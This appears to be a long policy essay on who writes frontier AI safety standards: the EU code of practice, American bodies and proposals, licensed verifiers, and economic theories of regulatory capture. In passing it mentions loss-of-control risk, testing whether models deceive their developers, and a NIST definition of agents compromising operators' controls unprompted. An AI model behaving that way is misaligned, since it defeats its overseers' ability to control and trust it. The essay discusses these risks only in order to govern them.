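The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and public authorities. It appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups and write the text. The appointees included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They published three drafts for comment and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

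The chairs of the code of practice could overrule objections, whereas a standards committee needs general agreement. Access to the chairs therefore mattered a good deal to participants. The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the ground that the code was addressed mainly to providers. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave providers privileged access, since other participants had much less opportunity to argue their case in person.

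The complaint has some force. People who have to comply with a rule usually know where it is impractical, but they also have the most reason to exaggerate its problems. The third draft shortened the list of risks that every provider had to assess, and members of the European Parliament protested that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The timing doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change. The chairs may have decided on their own to focus on the largest dangers, and some companies disliked the result anyway.

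About two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

### What "state of the art" requires

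The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a framework, much like the one California requires, and apply it to four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Both the framework and the signatory's evaluations of its models must be state of the art.

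The code distinguishes the "state of the art" from "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the most effective at the time. The state of the art goes beyond this and means the forefront of research, governance and technology. Suppose every large developer tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge by asking it questions, while university researchers have shown that further training on a small set of examples brings out knowledge the questions miss. A company that only asked questions could truthfully call its method best practice, but would find it much harder to call it state of the art.

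This makes the code less circular than the "industry-consensus best practices" in American law, though companies still have some influence over the test because the leading developers do much of the research and can keep a better method secret. The code's phrase also works like a dynamic reference, except that it points to no document. It cannot go out of date, but a company can't look up what it requires and may learn only in a dispute with the AI Office that the field had advanced.

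Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, must justify them, and may not go ahead with a model that fails them. The phrase "state of the art" mainly governs how well the company measures and reduces a risk, and does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore carry out equally good evaluations, get the same results and reach different decisions about release, each following its own framework. The AI Office could challenge the more permissive company, but it would have to dispute the criteria, and the code supplies no figure to compare them with.

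Other parts of the code also need interpretation, including Commitment 8, which requires signatories to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment using its text, purpose and legal context, compares it with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and offers providers a checklist. Drawing on industries with longer experience works fairly well for assigning responsibility, but it would help less with testing whether a model can deceive its developers, because other industries have little relevant experience.

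### Enforcement and the value of signing

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, examine a model directly, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

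The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises and make a company's promises binding.

The main benefit of signing is predictability. Because the Commission has judged the code adequate, it would be awkward for it to argue that a company had followed the code faithfully and still broken the law. It could still do so, because following the code creates no legal presumption of compliance. The Commission has also said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and the Act requires it to take their commitments into account when setting fines.

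Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties and must show that they meet them by other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information. The code, a voluntary document that large companies helped to shape, has therefore become the usual benchmark even for Meta, which rejected it.

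### The developers' proposal

A month after enforcement began, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for a larger industry role in writing safety standards, while governments were scrutinising recent hacking incidents involving AI. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that the companies argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". They also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

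The delays at JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, support the case for involving developers in writing the rules. A rule about cyberattacks that took three years to write would probably describe models no longer in use, and developers are often the first to see how people misuse the current ones. Common rules would also protect a cautious company from competitors that spend less on safety. Companies can't easily arrange that themselves, since an agreement between rivals to slow down might break competition law.

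The same record also counts against them. Companies take part in JTC 21, and it was still slow, mostly because its members found it hard to agree. Three or four frontier developers might agree faster, but by leaving out the people most likely to object. The developers would also be writing the test of their own conduct, which the twenty American organisations objected to in their letter to the Senate that month. "Alongside government oversight" could mean that officials approve each practice before it counts, or only that companies keep them informed. The proposal would be reasonable in the first case, provided the officials could insist on something stricter, but hard to defend in the second.

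### Delay and the last word

The code took about ten months from its opening meeting to publication, while the first harmonised standard took about forty-one months from request to citation. The comparison is unfair to the standard, because the code's phrase "state of the art" leaves open many of the technical questions that a standard is supposed to answer. Still, much of the difference probably comes from how each group made decisions. The code's chairs had the authority to finish a text that some participants disliked, while JTC 21 had to keep seeking agreement.

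The Commission has final approval over both standards and codes of practice, but this power is more useful for codes. When a standard is late or poor, refusing to cite it leaves companies with nothing to follow, and the pressure to postpone the law grows. Article 41 was meant to prevent this by letting the Commission write the missing text itself. The Commission would have needed to start well before the deadline, with enough technical staff, but in February 2026 it still had no plan to use the power. The duties on general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect as planned on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the late code was published, and would have done so without it.

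## The bodies that write or would write frontier AI standards

The European Commission can order a standard from CEN and CENELEC and refuse to cite the result. No American official has a similar arrangement for frontier AI. A state agency or court that wanted an outside document on catastrophic risk would have to look to an association of developers, a small federal centre or an international committee. None of these seems to have written a full standard on the subject. In 2026 company executives, legislators and a legal scholar proposed new bodies to write one.

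### The existing bodies

| Body | Who pays | Who decides what it publishes | Government's role | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its member companies | None | Reports on safety testing and frameworks; exchange of information about threats |
| Federal centre at the Commerce Department (CAISSI) | The federal government | Officials, who ask for public comment on drafts | It is a government body | Draft evaluation practices, advice on incidents, tests of models |
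| Joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, buyers of standards and the experts' employers | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Varies, since some national bodies are public and others private | ISO 42001 and other general AI standards |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Any "industry-consensus best practices" in the sense of California's SB 53 will probably form there. The Forum's membership is too narrow to meet the federal requirement of balance, but that requirement does not bind the states.

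The members also exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026, included a section on this arrangement. The slides distinguish information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. A company can share a lot of information with its competitors without informing the government.

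The ISO/IEC committee has the most formal procedure. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty participating bodies vote, eight can block a draft. The United States has one vote, regardless of how many frontier developers are based there. Companies have more influence earlier, when their employees help draft the text. The committee's best-known standard, ISO 42001, applies equally to a shop that uses a chatbot and a company that trains a frontier model, so it provides little guidance on biological weapons or loss of control.

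### The federal centre

The Commerce Department's centre, which is part of NIST, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 the administration had changed "AI" to "super intelligence" in the name, so the initials are now CAISSI and recent documents refer to "SI". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

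Its recent drafts deal with the measurement problems a frontier standard would have to solve. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 2026 on how to test language models and agents with automated benchmarks, and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. For example, an evaluator might give one group of biology students a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets in planning an experiment. Comments on that draft close in February 2027.

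The centre also advises on incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, from building technical controls to notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

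The state laws' equivalence clauses could give such guidance legal force, but only if its rules on who must report what, and how soon, were about as strict as the state's.

A state that relied on the centre would also depend on an organisation in some turmoil. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff already reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

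Being closer to the White House might help the centre get companies to cooperate, but it also makes technical documents easier for political officials to influence before publication. Nothing in these reports shows that officials have done so, but a state legislature might reasonably hesitate to give such documents legal force in advance.

### Proposals for a self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. Most of the 2026 proposals copy an American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Membership is compulsory, and the industry funds the organisation. Its rules bind members with the force of law, so AI developers could not ignore such a body the way they can ignore the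 Frontier Model Forum.

Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, proposed a version of FINRA for AI in April 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), his later article on the legal site Lawfare, recounts how quickly others took up the idea. In June, Google published a plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, with the same structure. Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

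The companies had a practical reason to want a formal system, because a developer can plan around a strict rule more easily than around case-by-case government decisions. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model that summer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

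In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay proposing a body to test frontier AI models. Kahn (2026) describes the plan in *A FINRA for AI?*. The leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would design the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models and then test those models, working with government laboratories on national security. At first, developers would voluntarily submit each model at least thirty days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the system could become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States.

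Starting with a voluntary phase makes some sense, because nobody yet knows which tests predict dangerous behaviour, and a bad test would do more damage once it was compulsory. But someone has to decide when the tests have proved effective. If developers have enough votes to make that decision, they can keep the system voluntary by never agreeing that the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code of practice, accepted the pragmatic argument but told Hassabis's supporters that they needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and he also wanted independent audits.

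Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulatory organisations. But, as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical expertise and security-clearance arrangements to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

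Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". According to Thomas, OpenAI argued in a policy paper that the federal centre had the core expertise to build on. In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. These positions are compatible, since a private body could write the rules and an expanded federal centre could supervise it.

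Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has favoured a government agency modelled on aviation regulation. An aviation regulator writes its own rules and can ground an aircraft, and manufacturers have no vote on either. Such an agency would give developers less control than the FINRA model, though it would still depend on them for much of its technical information.

### Board seats, funding and a public veto

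FINRA's critics have long accused it of being lenient with the brokers that fund it. Thomas thinks careful design can reduce the risk of capture in an AI body, and he gives more detail about that design than the company proposals he discusses.

Under his plan, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A candidate for an independent seat would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

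Thomas wants independent governors to be approved by a majority of both the public and the industry governors, so that they have the industry's respect. On a board like FINRA's, which has twelve public governors and ten from industry, a candidate would need seven public votes and six industry votes, so five industry governors could block anyone they expected to be strict. That seems like a lot of power to give the industry for the sake of respect. A nominating committee with an independent majority would choose the candidates, which helps, but industry governors could still reject one after another. Letting the supervisor fill a seat after a long deadlock would remove most of the incentive to do that.

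The public supervisor would also have to approve each rule before it took effect, a condition Thomas includes partly because of constitutional limits on private law-making. He argues that a self-regulatory organisation, left alone, serves its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping. To keep the rules from becoming outdated, the supervisor could request a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

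The European Commission's similar power under Article 41 did not prevent long delays. A supervisor's threat to write a missing rule itself works only if it employs people who could do so. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress pays civil servants. His private body could afford them, but the agency that is supposed to write rules in its place might not be able to.

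For funding, he proposes a charge on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by statute. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the money. This is better than direct contributions from the developers, but it doesn't fully separate the payers from the regulated companies, since Google, for one, both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

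He has the supervisor decide which companies must join, because existing members would be tempted to draw the boundary to suit themselves. Hassabis's plan would have the standards body decide, through its benchmarks. The difference matters most to new companies, because under Hassabis's plan their established rivals could decide both whether the rules apply to them and what the rules require.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including higher pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it never has. He also argues that a private board offers some independence from politics now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and the recent history of the federal centre supports this argument. But the same protection would make it difficult to remove a board that had become too close to the developers.

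### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

None of these plans had become law when the largest developers began organising their own body. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talks before Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

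The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

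Under the plan 李 describes, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that the federal centre had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add further tests, but they had not agreed how to divide the work.

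If the authority ran the tests, its staff would grade models made by the companies that founded it. Using outside auditors would avoid that, but the founders would still influence who qualified as an auditor and what counted as a pass. The choice also affects cost and secrecy. One central laboratory could keep dangerous test questions away from a dozen audit firms, which is an advantage when testing for biological and cyber risks.

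Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against such a body. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the authority could cover them later if their models reached a capability level that the authority itself would set. Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, has an obvious interest in faster development, and Meta has one in avoiding rules. But a company still has good reason to object when three competitors propose to decide which of its models need testing.

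Their opposition helped to stop the version with a public supervisor, and the three companies carried on with a version that had none. This may still be better for Meta, because nothing obliges it to join, but it seems worse for the public, since every safeguard that Thomas proposes against capture depends on a supervisor or a statute. Without a statute, the authority would also lack protection from competition law.

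The possible leaders under discussion for it included Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal centre. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Christiano's several roles show how few people have the relevant expertise and how hard it would be to keep developers, standard-writers and government advisers separate.

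The authority had apparently not launched by early December. If it does launch, its work can matter without any statute mentioning it, because a standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all follow would be a strong candidate for an "industry-consensus best practice" in California, New York and Illinois. The authority's rules for auditors could also supply the standards that Illinois's audit duty lacks.

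### Promises to the White House

Meanwhile, the administration obtained its own promises. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an accord in September that contained four commitments but no dates.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed in December that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have not agreed a deadline for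 the auditors to finish.

Meta and Nvidia, which resisted a shared standards body, have agreed to a deadline for writing their own standards. Six companies can meet the deadline with six different documents, so the agreement may produce no common standard. But it creates work for auditors long before Illinois's audit duty begins, so their methods may be the first to become established. The agreement does not require the companies to copy their new standards into the frameworks that California enforces, and a careful company lawyer might advise against doing so.

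### Licensed verifiers instead of a single rule-writer

The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act come from the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI, which Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private firms to work out how to achieve and check it. The regulated companies must buy the services of one of these firms but can choose which.

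California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 with support from the nonprofit Fathom, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not become law. It resembled a safe harbour, except that the protection depended on an outside assessment.

By December 2026 there were three serious federal proposals on frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.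 Unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, none of the three overrides stronger state laws, and all would let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals divide the work of writing tests from the work of judging results in different ways:

| Proposal | Who writes the tests | Who judges the results | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Its technical staff | Its separate enforcement staff | A federal supervisor approves rules and hears appeals |
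| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority | Undecided | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Each verifier | The same verifier | An official approves methods and can revoke licences |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

Verifiers have a clear advantage over a standards committee because a firm that finds a better way to test for deception can ask the licensing official to approve it without first persuading its competitors. Other verifiers can then copy it. If one verifier's method turns out to be useless, only its clients have relied on it, whereas a mistake in a single national standard would affect every developer.

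This arrangement is weak because each developer chooses and pays the firm that judges it. If six large developers were split equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and would risk losing half its income by failing one client's model. That client could move to a firm whose approved method suits it better, so competition could make the methods more lenient. The licensing official can counter this by comparing verifiers' results on the same model or by assigning verifiers to developers.

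Government evaluators would not risk losing clients. However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after eighteen months. Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest of the three bills, but they call that delay its biggest problem. The government would also have to recruit evaluators from the same small group of experts that the developers, the verifiers and the Standards Authority want to hire.

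## Theories of why industry standards are borrowed, captured or made circular

The shortage of experts is also the main reason for letting the industry write standards. Mueller and Yoo, who argue for private AI standards, cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs and doubt that government will ever match the knowledge spread across private firms. Developers know which safeguards work in practice, and they may follow a rule more willingly if they helped write it. The state also saves money because it can concentrate on holding companies to their commitments and policing unfair conduct in the committees.

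Private bodies may also react sooner to technical change, because agencies have slower procedures and often learn of a change long after the people who made it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose drafters spent more than a year on a law for single-purpose systems, then had to overhaul it when ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT's developers would have known about the change earlier. But companies that see a change early may still take a long time to agree on a response, as they did on the European committee for AI standards.

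Mueller and Yoo themselves warn against haste. In the 1980s ISO planned an elaborate set of standards for computer networks largely in advance, and many governments backed it. The Internet Engineering Task Force wanted to see a protocol working before approving it, and its simpler protocols won. That lesson is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. A network protocol could fail many times without doing much harm, but nobody wants to learn which safeguards against a biological weapon work by letting them fail repeatedly.

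A private standard can also apply in many countries at once, so a developer doesn't have to build a different system for each. Mueller and Yoo admit that this matters less for AI than it did for the internet, since a company can adapt a model to one country's rules without affecting its use elsewhere.

Mueller and Yoo present private standards as the best of several imperfect choices, and it is fair to compare committees with real agencies, which are also slow and short of staff. But they are defending voluntary standards. Much of their argument rests on competition, in which companies try several standards and keep the best, as they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks. When a law makes one standard compulsory, companies can no longer drop it for a better one. Mueller and Yoo raise this objection to government-written specifications, but it applies equally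 to private ones that a government makes binding.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, tries to give private standards legal force while preserving competition. He wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, which his plan resembles. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose to be certified by one. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects good oversight of AI to depend on AI tools, which agencies are slow to adopt. He also thinks companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

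Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer certified by that body should lose its protection. This is meant to keep developers from all choosing the most lenient body, because a careful company would have a reason to avoid a body that accepted careless ones. The proposal depends on the commission being willing to revoke a licence. If one lax body had certified four of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and officials might well look for a reason to avoid doing so.

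### How the test becomes circular

Suppose the largest developers all check their models for dangerous biological knowledge by asking them a fixed set of questions. A forum of those developers publishes the method as industry consensus. A law requires each developer to state how it incorporates industry-consensus practice, so each one writes the method into its own framework. An auditor then confirms that each developer asked the questions it committed to in its framework. Everyone can comply with the law this way without having to find out whether the questions detect dangerous knowledge.

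Let *s* measure how strict a company's safeguards are, and suppose the law requires every company to be at least as strict as the industry average. If all the companies are equally strict, they all comply, whether they are at *s* = 8 or *s* = 3, because the average is whatever level they share.

If a law requires companies to meet the industry average and their practices differ in strictness, at least one company is below the average and has to improve. But a company above the average may relax its practices, which lowers the average for everybody. The law therefore makes companies' practices more alike without setting how strict they end up. A law that required only the practice of the least strict company would not do even that, because every company would always comply.

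A circular test can still catch a company that does far less than its competitors, and it is easy to apply because the state doesn't have to decide for itself what is safe. It fails when the whole industry is too lax, which could well happen because companies under the same competitive pressure are likely to skip the same precautions. To avoid circularity, the test has to depend partly on something the companies don't control, such as a regulator's minimum, a record of actual harm or research from outside the industry. The European code's "state of the art" does this to some extent.

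### An illustration with five developers

How strict a standard is also depends on how the standards body votes. In a purely illustrative example, five developers vote on how strict a standard should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They would accept anything up to 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively, which are also the levels they practise now.

If the body needs unanimity, the strictest standard it can pass is 2. If it needs four votes out of five, it can pass 4, and if it needs only a simple majority, it can pass 5. If two outsiders who would accept any level join, a majority of the seven can pass 7, but the strictest standard that can pass unanimously is still 2.

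Most standards bodies work by consensus instead. Mueller and Yoo point out that if civil-society members made up 15% of such a body, it could pass a standard over the objections of most of them, as long as the other members had made a genuine effort to resolve the disagreement. They suggest requiring consensus within each class of members. That would protect the outsiders from a standard they thought too weak, but it would also give the developers a veto. If each class decided by majority, the strictest standard the seven could pass would fall from 7 back to 5, and if the outsiders rejected 5, there would be no standard.

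Suppose the five developers set the rule at 5 by majority vote and a law makes it binding. The effect depends on whether the two strictest developers keep their higher standards or drop to 5.

| Rule | What the five developers do | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Industry standard of 5, leaders stay | 5, 5, 5, 7, 9 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Industry standard of 5, leaders drop | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
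| Government floor of 6, leaders stay | 6, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Government floor of 6, leaders drop | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The industry's standard could leave average practice worse than it was with no rule. The government's floor of 6 would keep the average above the original 5.4, though only two of the five developers would have voted for it. The right floor is not necessarily 6, and a government that knew too little might choose 3, which would affect only one company, or 9, which only one company already meets.

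The average may also be the wrong measure. If the least careful developer is the most likely to cause a catastrophe, the binding 5 is a clear gain whatever happens to the average, because it raises the lowest level from 2 to 5. If the developer with the most capable model is the most likely to cause one, and that developer is at 9, its drop to 5 could outweigh all the other improvements.

### Weak rules and burdensome rules

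In the illustration, the developers that would find a strict standard costly vote it down. Critics of industry standards usually have this kind of capture in mind, and the classic source for it is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. The article is also hardly about weak rules, although its argument implies that an industry that gained from lax safeguards would try to acquire them. Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state, most of which need strictly enforced rules: money, control over the entry of new competitors,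 measures against substitute products, and price-fixing.

One of Stigler's cases concerns a technical standard, the limit on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck served had no bearing on how much weight the road could carry. Stigler also compared the states and found looser weight limits where the roads were better. But he found them too where farms had more trucks and where railway hauls were longer and so less exposed to competition from trucks, which have little to do with protecting roads.

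Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed when a dominant firm profits from burdening its smaller competitors. They observe that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a compulsory test adds $1 per customer to the large firm's costs and $4 to its competitors' costs. The competitors cut output, and the market price rises by $2. The large firm now earns $1 more on each customer, even before it gains any customers from its competitors. If customers had been willing to go without the product, the price would hardly have risen and the large firm would have lost money on the test.

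A rule can burden small firms even if nobody designed it to. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may improve safety and still reduce competition. For example, the cost of proving that a medicine works is far easier for large drug companies to bear than for small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

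In AI the worry is greatest for open-weight developers, which publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run or change it. Ball points out that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Many open developers therefore couldn't meet a standard that required monitoring, though a closed developer could. Ball similarly argues that courts might in effect hold an open developer liable however careful it had been, because a closed developer can always take more precautions.

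The same facts also support a safety argument. A dangerous open model is harder to control if users can remove its safeguards, so a rule that burdens open developers more may be a barrier to competition, a sensible precaution or both. Asking whether the rule prescribes a method or a result helps in judging it. A monitoring requirement could exclude open models whatever their abilities, whereas a ban on releasing models that give real help with a biological weapon would still allow harmless ones. Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own standards. That seems reasonable, provided a company could not escape the ordinary standards by publishing a dangerous model.

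Ball also worries about pressure from outside the technology industry. Lawyers, doctors and other professionals could press a central AI regulator to require a licensed person to check a model's work, much as the railways in Stigler's account benefited from limits on trucks. The danger is greater for a regulator of AI in general than for a body that deals only with catastrophic risk.

Mueller and Yoo think critics may exaggerate corporate dominance, since chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build products on the models want different things and can obstruct one another. This is plausible for a broad committee, but a body run by three or four frontier developers would lack most of that protection.

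### A self-regulator under threat

If companies have reasons to write weak standards, they need some pressure to write strong ones. Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on the threat of government regulation to provide it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models such a threat mathematically, using the case of fraud in financial services.

In the model, a client pays an agent to invest money. Only the agent learns how the investment did, so a dishonest agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. To keep the agent honest, the client can rely on penalties, which work only if somebody investigates, or offer a bonus for reporting a good result. A self-regulatory organisation decides how often to investigate, and it wants its members, the agents, to earn as much as possible. It therefore investigates rarely, so penalties deter little and clients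 have to offer large bonuses. Although the agents compete for clients, they end up with the market power of a monopoly.

The model then adds a government that cares about the clients and acts last. It sees how often the organisation investigates and can add more investigations, though these cost more because the government has less information. Clients bear that cost, and some take their money elsewhere, which hurts the agents too. The organisation therefore does better to investigate exactly as often as the government would have done alone, which leaves the government no reason to step in.

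Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, worked out examples for a laboratory test. In their main example, an organisation left to itself investigates 32% of the time, which gives its side a payoff of 17 and the clients 7. Under threat of government intervention, it investigates 67% of the time, and the payoffs are 11 and 13. The threat works by a narrow margin, because if the organisation had stayed at 32%, the government would have stepped in and left its side with 10 instead of 11.

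Even an inefficient government can make the organisation investigate much more often. In another group of examples, the organisation investigates 37% of the time with no government threat, 94% if the government's investigations cost twice as much as the organisation's, and 85% if they cost five and a half times as much.

To test the model, Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the organisation or the government over ten rounds for money. By the last rounds, 50% to 60% of the pairs made the choices that the model predicts, compared with the 11% they would expect from chance in the simpler versions of the game. They conclude that the results bear out the model, which slightly overstates the findings. Those playing the government nearly always chose well by the end, but those playing the organisation found it harder to anticipate the government's choices. Because all the players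 could see the payoffs in advance, the experiment is much stronger evidence about whether people can reason through such a threat than about whether real industries face payoffs like these.

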